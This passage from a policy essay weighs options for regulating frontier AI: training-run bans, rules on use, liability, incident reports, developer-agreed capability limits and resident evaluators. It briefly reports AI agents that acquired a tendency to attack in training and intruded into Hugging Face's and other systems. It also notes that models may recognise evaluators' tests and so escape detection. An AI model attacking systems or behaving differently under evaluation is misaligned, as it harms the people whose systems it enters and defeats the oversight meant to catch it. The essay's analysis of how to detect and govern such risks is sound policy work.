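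Inspectors would have to detect training runs. This is easier than detecting danger, but runs at this scale are harder to detect than runs at the current frontier. Under the assumptions used earlier for a 10^26 FLOP run, a 10^24 FLOP run takes about 1,000 chips for a month and costs about $1.4 million, which many companies and universities could afford. Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, argues that because of this verification problem, enforcing limits on frontier AI is fundamentally different from enforcing earlier controls on technologies with both civilian and military uses.

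Research is harder still to monitor, since an idea can fit in a short file or in someone's memory. Restrictions on research have a precedent: since 1946, the United States has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created. But nuclear weapons research has few civilian uses, while a better training method is useful to almost everyone who works on AI. American courts also rarely let the government stop people from publishing. If only careful researchers obeyed a ban, it could leave the work to the least careful people.

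A ban would forgo enormous benefits, because AI already contributes to mathematics, software security and weather forecasting. Supporters reply that most existing models could stay in use and that lost progress is recoverable, while a catastrophe may not be. In the screening calculation, this means they think R is far above 470. Their position is coherent, and poor detection strengthens it. But the conclusion also depends on how many future models would be dangerous, which nobody can measure, and on whether enough countries would comply. A ban that only some countries obeyed would still lose most of the benefits and might prevent little of the harm.

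### Regulating use and harm

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the search for dangerous models. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argued that safety depends mostly on who uses a model and for what. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender will add a link to a fake bank page. On this view, making a model that nobody can misuse would be like making a computer that nobody can misuse. They would put most defences closer to the harm, such as filters that catch fraudulent email, and judge a model's risk by how much it adds to what people can already do.

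They are right about a lot of misuse. OpenAI also found that changing the software and instructions around a model could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold, which gives their view some support. Ball and Ramakrishnan agree that safety is often not a property of a model, but they conclude that regulators should supervise the companies that build the surrounding systems. However, the attack on Hugging Face involved no malicious user whom a rule about use could have deterred. The agents had acquired the tendency to attack in training, and Hugging Face had no way to remove it.

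Rules about use can also be expensive, because there are far more uses than frontier developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required larger businesses to write impact assessments whenever AI could materially affect someone's access to services or employment. They argue that even a company that advertised a job on social media might have had to write one, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. The businesses would also have had to answer technical questions that AI researchers struggle with. A narrower law could avoid the absurd cases, but legislators would still have to predict how people will use AI, and those uses keep changing.

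Liability does not require regulators to predict which programs will produce dangerous agents. The law can make whoever caused a harm pay for it, which encourages developers to use what they know about their models even if regulators know nothing. Courts would still have to detect the harm and trace it to a developer. This was difficult in the summer of 2026, when some victims did not know whose AI had entered their systems and others had not noticed the intrusion. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell explained in 1998 that if courts trace only one harm in four to its source, damages must be four times the loss to give developers the same incentive as if every harm were traced.

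Liability's main weakness is that it takes effect after the harm. No company could pay for a catastrophe, so the threat of damages does not deter the worst outcomes in proportion to their size. Compulsory insurance would help with moderately large harms, and insurers would have their own reasons to inspect developers. But insurers set prices from records of past losses, which barely exist for autonomous AI. Liability is probably the best of these designs for small, reversible harms, since it does not stop anyone from releasing a harmless model.

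Mandatory incident reports would supply some of the missing records. They can conflict with liability, because a company that reports an incident gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it. Aviation has partly solved this problem. Since the 1970s, NASA has collected confidential reports of safety problems from pilots and others, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report unintentional violations. AI laws could similarly protect companies that report incidents early and punish those that conceal them. Companies would still have to compensate victims, or they could escape responsibility for harm by reporting it.

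### Limits agreed between developers

Developers know more about their models than any regulator, so they might set limits among themselves. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and move each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

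Each limit would, in effect, require a new safety case. The companies would need a shared measure of ability that none of them could easily manipulate, but they would not need to predict exactly which danger comes next. Perplexity, which OpenAI suggested, misses much of what reinforcement learning adds. Other measures could supplement it, and setting the limits low would allow for errors in all of them. However, limits that are too low would delay useful models, while limits that are too high would let every company reach a dangerous level at the same time, believing it had acted responsibly.

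A company that keeps to the limit also loses customers to one that doesn't. Each company would want to verify that the others were complying, so they would all have to show closely guarded information to competitors or to someone they all trust. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. The largest companies could also set limits that mainly hampered newcomers. Developers outside the agreement, including those in other countries, would be free to overtake its members.

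Government backing could solve some of these problems. An article in Lawfare describes a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. It could enforce them directly, and companies could appeal to a supervising agency and then to the federal courts. Critics expect such a body either to serve the industry or to stifle it, but the article argues that careful design of its governance and its relationship with the agency can limit both dangers. American stockbrokers already work under a similar system, but their regulators mostly look for known kinds of misconduct. An AI body would have to write rules about dangers that its members had only just discovered.

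### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators could work permanently inside AI companies instead of testing finished models from outside. US Representative Lori Trahan has proposed that the federal government accredit private organisations to do this and to alert enforcers when a company falls short. US nuclear power plants already have resident government inspectors. Resident evaluators could follow a model from training to use by staff, read the logs, and talk to the people who run the tests.

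At OpenAI, the people who handled the July outage did not know the significance of what another team had already seen. Better tests would not have fixed this. A resident evaluator who knew about both the outage and the other team's observations might have connected them, and would have had far longer to investigate than the six days that outside investigators got afterwards.

Evaluators who depend on a company for access may become reluctant to criticise it, and even independent ones can miss things. Dozens of examiners from a bank regulator were working inside JPMorgan Chase in 2012 when its London traders lost more than $6 billion. Rotating the evaluators, paying them from a common fund and guaranteeing their right to publish would make them more independent. But companies have legitimate secrets, so evaluators might have to give some findings only to the government. Evaluators would also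 be another group of people who could leak or steal the weights.

Evaluators from several organisations would together catch more dangerous models than one would, but they would also wrongly flag more harmless ones. If two evaluators each catch 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent, together they miss only 4% of dangerous models but flag nearly 10% of harmless ones. Evaluators who use similar tests will tend to miss the same models, particularly models that recognise both tests, so their combined miss rate would be higher than 4%. A second evaluator is most useful if it works differently from the first, for example by searching the company's incident logs while the first studies the model.
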